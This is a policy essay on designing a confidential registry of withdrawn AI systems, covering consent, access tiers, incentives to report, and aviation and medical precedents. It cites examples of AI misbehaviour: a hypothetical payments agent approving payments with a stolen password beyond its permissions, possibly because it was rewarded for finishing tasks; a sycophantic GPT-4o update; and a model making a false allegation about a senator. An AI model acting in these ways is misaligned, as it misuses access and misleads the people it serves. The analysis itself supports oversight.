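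## Who could query an AI registry, and with whose consent

A driver's record in the trucking system describes one person, and that person decides whether an employer may read it. An entry about a withdrawn AI system would describe a company's decision, but it might also contain a customer's files, users' conversations and the name of someone the system harmed. All of these parties have some claim to a say in who reads the entry, but if each had a veto, few entries would be shared.

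### Whose consent should count

The reporting firm has the most obvious claim to decide who sees an entry, because it wrote the entry and bears most of the consequences. Requiring its consent protects its trade secrets, its reputation and its position in a lawsuit. These commercial interests are arguably weaker than a driver's interest in keeping an addiction private, and the firm has the most reason to refuse when the entry is most alarming. Requiring consent is still a sensible default when a prospective buyer asks for a named entry, because that buyer can choose another product. It is a bad rule for people who already depend on the system or a closely related one. When the invented company Corvane found that its payments agent, Tally, had approved payments with a stolen password, customers of other agents built on the same parent model needed a warning whether or not Corvane agreed.

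A business customer has a narrower interest. Suppose one of Tally's pilot customers had left the administrator's password in a shared folder and would prefer that nobody heard about it. If the customer could veto the whole entry, it could keep the hazard from everyone else to avoid embarrassment. Readers rarely need the customer's name, so the customer should control only the release of its name and files. OpenAI's disclosures already work roughly like this, since an affected organisation can decline to be named.

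Users' conversations need protection. The evidence against the sycophantic GPT-4o update presumably included chats in which people discussed their mental health. A firm couldn't realistically ask thousands of users for permission, and it shouldn't treat their silence as consent. The simplest solution is to keep real conversations out of the registry entry and reproduce the failure with invented prompts. If the failure can't be reproduced, a vetted evaluator could read the logs on the firm's computers, with names removed. Safety would seldom have to override users' privacy, because the useful information is how the model behaved.

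Third parties who were harmed may want secrecy or publicity. Hugging Face would have had good reason to want time to close its security holes before details of the break-in spread. Senator Blackburn, by contrast, herself published the false allegation Gemma made about her. A harmed person should control the use of their name, and a harmed organisation should get a few days to make repairs. Neither should be able to block the registry entry, and the reporting firm should not be able to cite a victim's privacy as a reason for secrecy if the victim wants people to know.

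Customers, users and victims would therefore control details about themselves, while the reporting firm would control who sees the named entry. The host should override a refusal when the reader could still prevent serious harm to somebody. It should release a customer's or victim's name only if the reader can't find the danger without it, such as when the agent stole credentials from a supplier that the reader also uses.

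Under its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic interviews models when it retires them but does not commit to acting on their preferences, so a model has no veto. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes how Anthropic granted that model's wish for somewhere to publish essays, but still makes no commitment to honour every preference.

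### Tiers of access

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes different levels of access for different recipients of safety information. Governments would see the most, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would see risk assessments, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards, but not commercially sensitive details of how a firm builds its models. Developers would receive information only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to join and prevent free-riding.

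Under a reciprocity rule, developers could query the registry only if they also reported to it. This would suit rival developers if the registry allowed for firms with nothing to report. A careful developer might go a year without a safety withdrawal, and it could keep its access by signing a statement saying so. Excluding a competitor altogether could raise problems under competition law.

Reciprocity suits deployers less well because a hospital, for example, doesn't withdraw models, but it could contribute by reporting failures it sees in use. According to Axios, the draft of SAFE, the proposed exchange for AI security incidents, similarly calls for participation from deployers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as developers.

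Evaluators need the most technical detail. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that an agent's harness, the software around the model that can see everything the agent does, is like an aircraft's flight recorder. He argued that cybersecurity experts who could examine it after an accident would be better at choosing controls for the industry. But a harness's logs may contain passwords and private conversations, so only a few vetted evaluators should see them, and only for a particular investigation. Outside researchers can also contribute to the registry, since a flaw they report could lead a developer to withdraw a system. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends a standard report for flaws that researchers find and a central organisation to coordinate these reports.

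An insurer covering a company's use of agents has much the same interest as a buyer, so it could make the same queries about the systems its client runs. Letting it browse every named entry would be a mistake, because it could charge higher premiums to the firms that report most honestly. Anonymized statistics would be enough to price a general type of risk.

Regulators' access is the most contested. Kolt and colleagues would disclose names to government bodies that can keep those names secure. The Frontier Model Forum is exploring ways to share information with governments. A regulator that could read everything might notice a pattern that individual firms missed, but it could also punish the firms that reported. A voluntary registry could reasonably give regulators every de-identified alert, and a named entry when the danger is serious enough to override consent. The law may entitle them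 to more.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Once someone has read an entry, the registry also has to control whom they pass it on to. Cybersecurity teams do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, in which the source of a piece of information attaches a label that sets how far recipients may share it. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the standard, and the US government's cybersecurity agency officially adopted version 2.0 in November 2022, according to CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels:

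- RED is for the individual recipients only. In a meeting, that means the people present.
- AMBER allows recipients to share information within their organisation and with its clients, if those people need to know. A stricter version, AMBER+STRICT, excludes the clients.
- GREEN allows sharing within a wider community, but not through public channels.
- CLEAR places no limit on sharing.

CIRCL's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2* lists a security notification sent to a whole sector as an example of the GREEN label. A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows must get explicit permission from the source. The source can also add its own restrictions.

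A registry would have to change some of the standard's definitions. The standard defines "clients" as those who receive cybersecurity services, which wouldn't cover most customers of an AI developer. Under the standard, if nobody defines the community for GREEN, recipients should assume it means the cybersecurity and defence community, which is far too wide for a confidential exchange among AI firms.

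The labels also don't restrict how recipients use the information. A rival could keep an AMBER+STRICT entry inside the company and still use it to plan a sales campaign against the reporting firm. The registry would therefore also need limits on use, like those in the Forum's agreement. FIRST says the protocol is not a formal classification scheme and is not intended to affect freedom of information laws, so a public body might have to release a document despite its label.

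The labels and tiers could fit together as follows.

| Reader | Available without a fresh request | Available with the reporting firm's consent | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | De-identified alerts | Named entries | GREEN for alerts, within the registry's membership; AMBER+STRICT for named entries |
| Deployers | Limited queries; urgent warnings about systems they use | Full entry for a product they are considering | AMBER+STRICT |
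| Evaluators | De-identified alerts | Named entry and logs for one investigation | RED for logs |
| Insurers | Statistics; limited queries about a client's systems | Full entry for those systems | AMBER+STRICT |
| Regulators | De-identified alerts; named entries in an emergency | Other named entries, unless the law already requires them | AMBER+STRICT |
| The public | Statistics and general lessons | Anything the firm agrees to publish | CLEAR |

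### A hospital buys an agent

Suppose that in April 2027 a hospital is considering Restock, an agent that reorders medicines for its wards. Corvane built Restock on Base 7, which is also the parent model of Tally.

The hospital starts with a limited query for Restock's exact version and its declared parent. It learns that Restock has no entry, but a product with the same parent does. Corvane agreed to limited queries when it joined the registry, so the host doesn't need to ask for its consent again. If the hospital had found nothing, it would have known only that nobody had reported a withdrawal.

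The host then sends Corvane a consent request that names the hospital and the product it wants to buy. Corvane has ten working days to reply, and silence counts as refusal. If Corvane agrees, the hospital can run a full query and read Tally's entry with the names of the pilot customers removed. The hospital learns how Tally got the password, and that Corvane isn't sure why the agent used it.

The hospital might still buy Restock, but it now knows to remove passwords from its shared folders, make its pharmacy software reject approvals from the agent, and ask Corvane to repeat the Tally test on Restock.

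If Corvane refuses, no law automatically stops the purchase, as one would stop a driver who refused from working. The hospital has to state in its tender that it will not buy agents that handle medicines from a supplier that refuses a full query, and this rule should apply to every bidder. A single hospital might just lose access to a good product, but a group that buys for 200 hospitals could probably get most suppliers to agree.

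Consent gets more difficult if a small company built Restock on Corvane's model. Corvane would still control the entry for Tally, so the small company could lose the sale if Corvane refused consent. The small company should ask for a promise of consent in its contract before building anything on Base 7.

### A rival asks about a training method

A rival developer that plans to reward its agent for finishing tasks may want to know whether this has gone wrong elsewhere. If the developer has never heard of Tally, it can't name the system whose record it needs. The registry's host could ask every reporting firm for consent, but that would reveal the developer's plans to its competitors.

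A de-identified alert would avoid this. When Corvane files its entry, the host writes a version that omits the company, product, parent model, dates and number of customers, and sends it to every member. The rival learns what the agent did and that its developer suspects, with low confidence, that a reward for finishing tasks caused it. This answers the rival's question about as well as the full entry would.

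The alert works only if it describes the training method. Under the scheme Kolt and colleagues propose, an incident report to other developers would describe the hazardous use but omit the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. The rival would then read about a stolen password without learning that its own plan might cause the same problem. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between what to share and what to withhold is unclear, because an alignment technique can both reduce risk and help make a model capable. The host could name the kind of reward that Corvane used but omit the formula, the data and the scale of the training.

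An even better alert would include a reusable test, like those the SAFE draft envisages. The rival could plant a password in a shared folder, delay human approval, and run its agent 100 times. If the agent misbehaves as often as Tally did, in 3% of runs, the chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The test would be useful even if Corvane's theory about the reward were wrong.

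Repeated testing also suits the way agents fail. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that agent failures are often behavioural and unpredictable, with "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". A developer can't find such a failure by checking its software against a list.

Firms would consent to these alerts once, when they join. Corvane could have a few days to correct errors and point out details that might identify it, but should not be able to block the alert.

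### What a refusal reveals

A consent requirement may give the reporting firm less privacy than it seems to. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that when sellers can prove their quality, silence can reveal a bad product. The argument is known as unravelling because sellers give up their silence one after another, starting with those who have the best products.

Suppose ten suppliers bid for the hospital's contract. The seriousness of their withdrawal records runs from 0, for a clean record, to 9, with one supplier at each level. The hospital knows this but not which supplier has which record. If all ten refused to release their records, it would assume that each was average, at 4.5. The suppliers from 0 to 4 would look better than that by consenting, so they consent. The hospital now knows that the other five range from 5 to 9, with an average of 7, so the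 suppliers at 5 and 6 consent too. The average of those left is 8, so the supplier at 7 consents, and then the one at 8. Only the supplier at 9 still refuses, and the hospital can infer its record from the refusal.

In practice, some firms with clean records would refuse consent for other reasons, such as a general policy of secrecy. If 20 of 100 products have a withdrawal on record and every firm with a clean product consents, any refusal means the product has a record. If firms instead refuse for 10% of the clean products and half of those with a record, eight refusals involve clean products and ten involve products with a record, so 56% of refusals indicate a record. If they refuse for 30% of the clean products, the figure drops to 29%, not far above the 20% that the hospital would have assumed anyway.

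With advance consent to limited queries, the hospital no longer has to guess whether there is an entry. Unravelling then applies to how serious the entry is. This helps buyers, who could get most records without a law that forces disclosure. But firms that join cannot expect to refuse a full query without anyone drawing conclusions. A voluntary registry also perversely favours firms that never file an entry, since they look clean and can consent to everything.

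### Guessing the source among six firms

De-identification protects a firm only if readers can't work out who it is. When one of the Forum's six members receives an alert from another, it can rule itself out, which leaves five candidates and a 20% chance of guessing correctly. If the alert concerns an agent that makes payments and only two of the five sell such agents, the chance rises to 50%. If the reader also knows that one of those two ended a pilot that week, it can be almost certain. Kolt and colleagues note that readers may also infer a developer's identity from the evaluations it ran.

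A larger group would, in principle, make it harder to tell which firm an alert came from. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists BlackRock, Capital One and Visa among the members of the alliance behind SAFE. Singling out one firm from 120 takes at least seven yes-or-no facts, compared with three for one from five. But an alert about a failure in training a frontier model is unlikely to come from Visa, so readers would rule out most of the 120 and be left with a handful of candidates.

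The host could wait until several firms had reported the same kind of failure and then combine their reports into one alert. With so few firms, this would be slow. Suppose each of six firms files four entries a year, spread evenly and at random over eight kinds of failure, for an average of three entries per kind a year. After one firm reported a failure, it would take an average of 2.7 more entries of that kind, or about 11 months, for two other firms to report it too. The remaining firms might well make the same mistake in that time.

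Readers may also blame the wrong company. If they narrow an alert down to two firms and pick one at random, they will be wrong half the time. The innocent company will want to deny involvement, but denials, like consent, can expose the firm that stays silent. If four of five candidates deny involvement, readers can identify the fifth. The registry should therefore forbid its members from commenting on who was or wasn't behind an alert.

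Firms should probably assume that close rivals will often recognise them even when their names are removed. Removing names still has some value, because a competitor's guess isn't proof and outsiders usually have less information to identify a firm. Against rivals, though, limits on sharing and use protect firms more dependably than anonymity does.

### Queries that reveal plans

Searches can also reveal the querying firm's secrets. A developer that searches for failures of a particular training method reveals that it may be about to use the method, and a hospital's searches reveal which suppliers are on its shortlist. Private set intersection, a family of cryptographic techniques, could hide much of this. In the basic version, which *Flexible and Robust Privacy-Preserving Implicit Authentication* (2015) attributes to Freedman, Nissim and Pinkas, a client and a server each have a list, and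 the client learns only which items are on both. Other versions reveal only the number of shared items.

Suppose, for example, that the hospital is considering products 3 and 7. It writes the formula P(z) = (z − 3)(z − 7), which equals zero only when z is 3 or 7. It then encrypts the numbers in the formula so that the host can calculate with them but not read them. For each withdrawn product y, the host picks a new random number r, calculates r × P(y) + y in encrypted form and sends back the result. If product 7 has been withdrawn, the hospital decrypts the result as 7, because P(7) is zero. If product 5 has been withdrawn, the hospital gets a meaningless number, because P(5) is −4 and the host has multiplied it by r. The host never learns which products the hospital asked about, and the hospital never learns that product 5 was withdrawn.

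*Improved Secure Efficient Delegated Private Set Intersection* (2020) describes a scheme in which a cloud service compares two clients' lists without learning either list or the overlap, as long as it doesn't collude with a client. This would be of limited use here, because the registry's host has to read the entries to write alerts.

Private set intersection can't stop a firm from lying about what it wants to know. As *Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase for Efficient Private Set Intersection* (2022) points out, a dishonest party can substitute a different list for its own and learn parts of the other party's. If there were only 500 AI products on the market, a competitor could enter all 500 and obtain the complete list of withdrawn ones. The host could cap the number of products in each query, or require a certificate that the firm was considering each product. A supplier could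 provide that certificate, but it would then know which firm was asking.

Some protocols also reveal how long the lists are. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) examines one that leaks the size of each list, the number of items they share and the number of distinct items across both. A developer that suddenly checked 40 training methods instead of two would reveal that it was planning something. The paper proposes adding a random number of dummy items to blur the totals.

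Near matches are harder to find because basic private set intersection detects only identical items, so it would miss a fine-tuned version of a withdrawn model. *Distance-Aware Private Set Intersection* (2021) studies ways to match similar items and shows that one lightweight protocol is unsafe for some inputs. If the protocol accepts up to 10 differences as a match, two items with 11 to 19 differences should produce only a rejection, but one party can learn the other's entire item.

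Even if a limited query is perfectly private, the hospital loses that privacy when it asks for the full entry, because Corvane has to know who is asking before it can consent. Rival developers could keep their plans private more simply, by downloading every alert and searching the alerts on their own computers. If six firms each filed four entries a year, there would be only 24 alerts a year to download.

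## Why firms report or stay silent

A registry is useful only if firms file entries, but each entry gives a firm's rivals and customers information they could use against it. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues list four things that may keep a developer from disclosing harm: legal liability, closer scrutiny by regulators, a damaged reputation and a competitive disadvantage. They warn that even a well-meant mandate may produce only superficial compliance if it ignores these incentives.

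### The decision to file

Suppose that Corvane, the invented company that withdrew its payments agent Tally, is deciding whether to file an entry. Filing would cost it an amount C in lawsuits, lost sales and help to rivals. It would also earn Corvane a year's access to other firms' entries, worth B. If Corvane stays silent, there is a probability q that somebody discovers the hidden withdrawal, and Corvane then pays a penalty F. Silence therefore costs qF on average, and Corvane files if

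B + qF ≥ C

In an invented example, with figures in millions of dollars, filing would cost Corvane 10 in lawsuits, 6 in lost sales and 4 by helping rivals, so C is 20. Access is worth 4 and the chance of discovery is 0.2. The penalty has to reach 80, because 4 + 0.2 × 80 = 20. If legal protection removes the lawsuits, C falls to 10 and a penalty of 30 is enough. Halving the cost of filing cuts the necessary penalty by more than half because the value of access stays the same.

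| Situation | C | B | q | Smallest F that makes Corvane file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legal protection | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Legal protection halves the cost of filing | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Discovery becomes twice as likely | 20 | 4 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Corvane shelved the system before release | 20 | 4 | 0.05 | 320 |
| Corvane gets access whether or not it files | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 100 |

The chance of discovery depends heavily on how many outsiders know. If each of Tally's 40 pilot customers independently has a 1% chance of making the withdrawal public, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. A model shelved before release has no customers, so Corvane's risk of disclosure would come mainly from its own staff. Penalties are therefore weakest for cases like OpenAI's long-running internal model.

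F includes every loss Corvane suffers from being caught. If discovery also brings the lawsuits and lost sales Corvane had hoped to avoid, those account for 16 of the 80, so the formal penalty needs to be only 64.

A voluntary registry would struggle to impose a penalty of that size. Expelling Corvane for five years would cost the firm 20, at 4 a year, and Corvane would still file only if filing cost it 8 or less. If members with nothing to report can keep their access by signing a statement, Corvane could sign a false one. Filing would then earn it no extra access, so it would file only if the cost was 4 or less. A voluntary registry therefore has to keep the cost of filing very low, and legal protection alone may not do this because it doesn't bring back lost customers.

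The model treats a company as one person who knows all the figures. In practice, engineers may want to warn their peers while lawyers advise against it. Nobody at Corvane could say whether q is 0.1 or 0.3.

### Free-riding

A firm may not file an entry even when the entry would save the industry more than it costs the firm. Suppose an entry costs Corvane 20 to file and saves each of five rivals 5, or 25 in total. Corvane receives none of those savings, so it would rather read its rivals' entries and file none of its own. If every firm reasons this way, the registry stays empty.

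Economists studied the same problem when the US government began encouraging companies to share information about cyberattacks. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled firms that each decide how much to spend on security. Sharing information lets a firm spend less to reach the level of security it would have chosen on its own. But each firm also has an incentive to break the sharing agreement and benefit from the others' spending. They found that firms invest too little in security unless something counters this incentive.

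AI developers could free-ride on testing as well as on reporting. A developer that expects to hear about hazards from its rivals may run fewer tests of its own, and if all developers do this, they will find fewer hazards to report.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result. In their model, competing firms choose their prices, how much to invest in security, and how much security information to share. A firm that shares more has reason to invest more, and vice versa. Sharing is also more valuable when the firms' products are close substitutes, which is surprising because close rivals would seem to have the most to lose from helping each other.

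It is doubtful that this applies to AI withdrawals. Both models are about defending computers against attackers, and advice on blocking an attack reveals fairly little about how a firm builds its product, while an entry about a training method that went wrong reveals much more. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, think that competition in AI may inhibit voluntary reporting, and note that developers have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. The optimistic result probably fits jailbreaks best, which the Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange.

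Gailmard and colleagues suggest offering firms that report benefits such as aggregated industry data, benchmarks or technical support. These give firms more reason to report only if firms that don't report can't get them too. A public list of lessons therefore improves safety but weakens the incentive to join the registry, because firms can read it without reporting.

### What should trigger an entry

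The figures so far are for a case where Corvane has already withdrawn Tally. If withdrawing creates a duty to report, that duty also affects whether Corvane withdraws Tally.

Suppose that keeping Tally on the market would cost Corvane 40 in refunds, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, while withdrawing it would cost 30 in lost revenue. Without a registry, Corvane withdraws it. Now suppose Corvane must report any withdrawal to a registry, with a penalty of 80 for hiding one. Reporting costs 20 and gives Corvane access worth 4, so withdrawing Tally would cost 46 in total. Corvane then keeps a dangerous product on the market because that is cheaper than withdrawing and reporting it.

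Raising the penalty for hiding a withdrawal wouldn't help, because a firm can avoid the penalty by never withdrawing a system. Legal protection would help. If it lowered C to 10, reporting would add only 6 to the cost of withdrawing, bringing the total to 36, and Corvane would again withdraw Tally.

Corvane could also withdraw Tally and call it a routine retirement. This is ordinary concealment with a lower chance of discovery, since developers often retire products. At a q of 0.05, deterring it would take a penalty of 320.

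The alternative is to make the duty to report depend on the hazard. Corvane would have to report once it found that Tally had used a password nobody had given it, whatever it then did with the product. Reporting would add 16 to the cost of each option, so withdrawing would cost 46 and continuing 56. Corvane would withdraw Tally, as it would have without a registry.

One weakness of requiring firms to report when they find a hazard is that they can dispute whether they have found one, whereas a withdrawal is hard to dispute. Wei and Heim write that when the US road safety regulator's rules on disclosing defects were unclear, carmakers denied that defects existed, answered questions in confusing language and insisted that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One carmaker later issued a voluntary recall for the same problems the regulator had identified.

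A duty to report every alarming test result may give firms a reason to run fewer tests, since they can't report hazards they never find. A registry could reduce this temptation by also counting hazards that a competent developer should have found, but someone would then have to decide which hazards those are.

The best trigger for filing is probably a hazard described in concrete terms, such as an agent exceeding its permissions in a release test. As a check, if a firm withdrew a system without filing, a senior officer would have to sign a short statement of the reason. An honest firm could do this in minutes, and the officer would be personally accountable for a false statement. A firm that had hidden a hazard would still have some reason not to withdraw the system, so the registry should also accept late entries without penalty if they are filed at the time of withdrawal.

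### Pilots' reports to NASA

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives a vast number of voluntary reports. It grew out of a failure to share information between competing airlines. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

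The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and soon handed the reports over to NASA, which doesn't license pilots or punish them. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask NASA for reports, and a regulation bars it from using them in enforcement. NASA explains that analysts for its Aviation Safety Reporting System may not hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

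Suppose a pilot drifts below her assigned altitude and files a report, with her name on a strip at the top of the form. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and one may phone her with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to her as a receipt, without keeping a copy. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* adds that the analysts remove identifying details and that NASA destroys the original report.

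The FAA may still hear about the mistake from another source, such as an air traffic controller. It can then find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event involved no crime or accident and did not show that she lacked the competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
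- She sent the report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The waiver makes filing a report something like free insurance against a fine. If the FAA has a one in five chance of finding out about a violation and the fine would be $5,000, the waiver is worth $1,000 to the person reporting, and the form takes about half an hour. Reporting is voluntary, but it works partly because people want to avoid the fine.

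Reports of accidents and crimes get none of this protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. If an AI registry adopted this rule, it would protect entries about hazards found in testing but not an entry about a system that had killed someone. That limit is reasonable, since protecting reports of near misses doesn't deprive any victim of a claim.

### What report counts can show

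ASRS received about 400 reports a month early on, and by 2026 it generally received over 10,000 a month. NASA has collected more than 2.3 million reports and sent out over 8,150 safety alerts, or one for roughly every 280 reports. An AI registry with a few dozen entries a year couldn't rely on that volume of reports, so each entry would have to contain enough evidence to be useful by itself.

The number of reports does not measure how often things go wrong. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop does not show whether a given flight was safer. Several people may report one event, and NASA merges their reports into a single record. Only some reports go into the public database, and *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not verify them.

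Even a fall in reports during normal traffic is ambiguous. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a similar programme for business aviation, saw monthly reports fall from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests seasonal effects and safer flying as explanations, but acknowledges that lower participation may also have contributed.

The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that safety researchers prefer rates, such as fatal accidents per flight or per mile, to raw counts. Counts of AI incidents are also hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported that incidents in a database kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, rose by almost 50% between April and October. The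 database collects media reports, so the rise could reflect more accidents, more use of AI or more interest from journalists.

A withdrawal registry could divide each firm's withdrawals by the number of models it considered for release. A developer with four withdrawals out of 40 candidates would then have a lower rate than one with two out of five. A high rate could mean that a developer is careless or that it tests unusually hard, so customers who read the rate as a safety ranking would penalize developers for thorough testing.

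### Why the aviation model may not transfer to firms

ASRS reports come from individuals, not businesses, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to renew the programme's permission to collect information. A withdrawal registry would depend on reports from companies. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears for her licence, and the FAA can remove that fear because it controls licences. Corvane fears lawsuits, lost customers and stronger rivals, and no single agency controls all three.

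In its filing, NASA expected ASRS to receive about 126,000 reports a year, with airlines forwarding some 107,000 of them from their internal programmes. But these are employees' reports about events on particular flights, so an airline that forwards one isn't announcing that it has grounded a type of aircraft.

NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System for railway workers, which offers confidentiality and protection from punishment similar to those in its aviation system. A railway's staff can take part only if the company signs an agreement with the regulator. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railroads had joined, and that some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. NASA expected around 4,000 reports a year from the rail system. Aviation and rail differ in size, but NASA runs both systems and their basic design is the same, so the railway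 companies' reluctance is a likely reason for much of the gap in reporting.

An AI registry could accept confidential reports from individual engineers, who could describe a near miss without their employer's approval. This would raise the chance that someone discovers a hidden withdrawal. But an engineer usually can't hand over logs and test results that belong to the company. And because there are so few frontier developers, the employer might recognise the case and guess who reported it.

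NASA argues that it would lose a significant amount of safety data if the legal protections were removed. This is plausible, but NASA was defending its own programme and nobody has tested the claim. Some systems do without such protection. Gailmard and colleagues list none for the CERT Coordination Center, a long-running clearing house for software vulnerabilities. But many of its reports come from outside researchers, who have less to lose than the company that wrote the software. SAFE's draft has no safe harbour either, yet SAFE would ask firms to report on themselves.

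### Hospitals and the National Practitioner Data Bank

The National Practitioner Data Bank relies on reports required by law, and American hospitals have found ways to avoid making them. Congress ordered it in 1986 to stop incompetent doctors from escaping their records by moving to another state, and it opened in September 1990. Malpractice insurers must report any payment they make on behalf of a doctor. A hospital must report a doctor if it restricts the doctor's right to practise there for more than 30 days because of competence or conduct, or if the doctor gives up that right while under investigation. State licensing boards report disciplinary action.

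Hospitals must also query the Data Bank when a doctor applies to practise there and every two years afterwards. If a hospital skips a query and a patient later sues, the court treats the hospital as if it had known what was in the record. The public can't look up a doctor by name.

Hospitals find the duty to query easy to obey because they learn about risky applicants and protect themselves in court. Reporting a doctor gives a hospital no comparable benefit, and the doctor may sue or, if they bring in patients, take that business elsewhere.

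Before the National Practitioner Data Bank opened, the government predicted that hospitals would file 5,000 reports a year, but they filed an average of about 650. *Hospital Peer Review and the National Practitioner Data Bank* (Baldwin et al., 1999) found that only 34% of 4,743 hospitals reported any restrictions between 1991 and 1995. *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight* (2009), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that almost half of hospitals had never filed a report by the end of 2007.

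It is hard to believe that nearly half of all hospitals had nothing to report in 17 years. Still, these numbers don't prove that any particular hospital concealed anything. A small hospital might go years without disciplining a doctor, and the prediction may have been poor.

The law did not require some of the missing reports. Public Citizen described hospitals that kept suspensions to 30 days or less so that they would not have to report them. In the model, F is zero for a 29-day suspension, even if everybody knows about it.

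Malpractice settlements have a similar gap, known as the corporate shield. If a patient drops the doctor from the claim and settles with the hospital alone, the insurer has paid only on the hospital's behalf and doesn't have to report the doctor. The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, raised this problem in *National Practitioner Data Bank* (2000).

The Data Bank also gives real evidence of the trigger problem. *Impact of the National Practitioner Data Bank on Resolution of Malpractice Claims* (Waters et al., 2003) found that doctors became less likely to settle after the Data Bank opened, especially when the payment would have been under $50,000. For a small claim, the damage from being reported could easily outweigh the money at stake. Doctors settled less because settling led to a report, and Corvane would likewise make fewer withdrawals if each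 one had to be reported.

An AI registry could easily repeat both of the Data Bank's gaps. If it required entries only for withdrawals lasting over a month, firms would have a good reason to restore a system after four weeks, so it should require entries for withdrawals of any length. Naming a withdrawn product but not the model underneath it would be like leaving out the doctor's name, which is another reason to make the parent model a compulsory field.

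### Mandatory, voluntary or both

Mandatory reporting can change behaviour when the rules leave few loopholes. Wei and Heim cite research finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10% on average. Many of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption to avoid reporting thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw about 13% fewer consumer complaints about breaches.

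Mandates also produce most of the reports in some systems. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's reporting programme for drugs and medical devices, because the law requires them to. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) found that voluntary reporting in American health care missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

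The case for voluntary reporting is that it can capture events a mandate would miss. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm. A law that covers only deaths and serious injuries would miss nearly all of these incidents. Requiring firms to report everything could overwhelm the registry's host with trivial reports, and punishing firms for near misses would discourage them from recording any. Wei and Heim add that few reporting systems manage to serve both learning and accountability, because people withhold information when the same report can lead to a fine.

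Most of these proposals therefore combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. Gailmard and colleagues would start with a mandate for narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reports. Dixon and Frase would add a third channel for the public. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Bloomberg Government that companies should have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Under her proposal, reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary.

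Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that sweeping reporting requirements would be cumbersome for developers and could backfire by producing information that isn't very useful. Reporting could also open firms to litigation, and he thinks a proposal that did this would be unlikely ever to take effect.

Jeanmarie replies that a well-designed system would reduce the risk of litigation. A company being sued has to show that it acted reasonably, and taking part in industry-wide monitoring gives it documents to prove that. This is true for a company that reports a hazard and fixes it quickly, but the same documents also show when the company learned of it. If Corvane reported the stolen password in March and an identical theft occurred in July, plaintiffs would use its entry as evidence that it had known about the hazard since March. Her argument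 is much stronger if the law limits how plaintiffs can use an entry.

Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, says that security failures tend to become public eventually, and that until they do, only the attackers know about them. In the model, this means q is higher than firms think. This is probably true of a breach whose stolen data goes on sale, but much less likely for a model that a developer quietly shelved.

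Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database argues that without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. Careful developers would therefore benefit from better data about all companies. But they would all benefit no matter which firms supplied the data, so this gives each firm little reason to file first.

Thierer's argument about useless information is strong against a broad mandate but much weaker against a narrow one. He himself suggests focusing on critical incidents that involve very specific capabilities, which is close to what Jeanmarie proposes, as do Gailmard and colleagues. His worry about litigation applies even to a narrow mandate, since the worst incidents are the most likely to end up in court.

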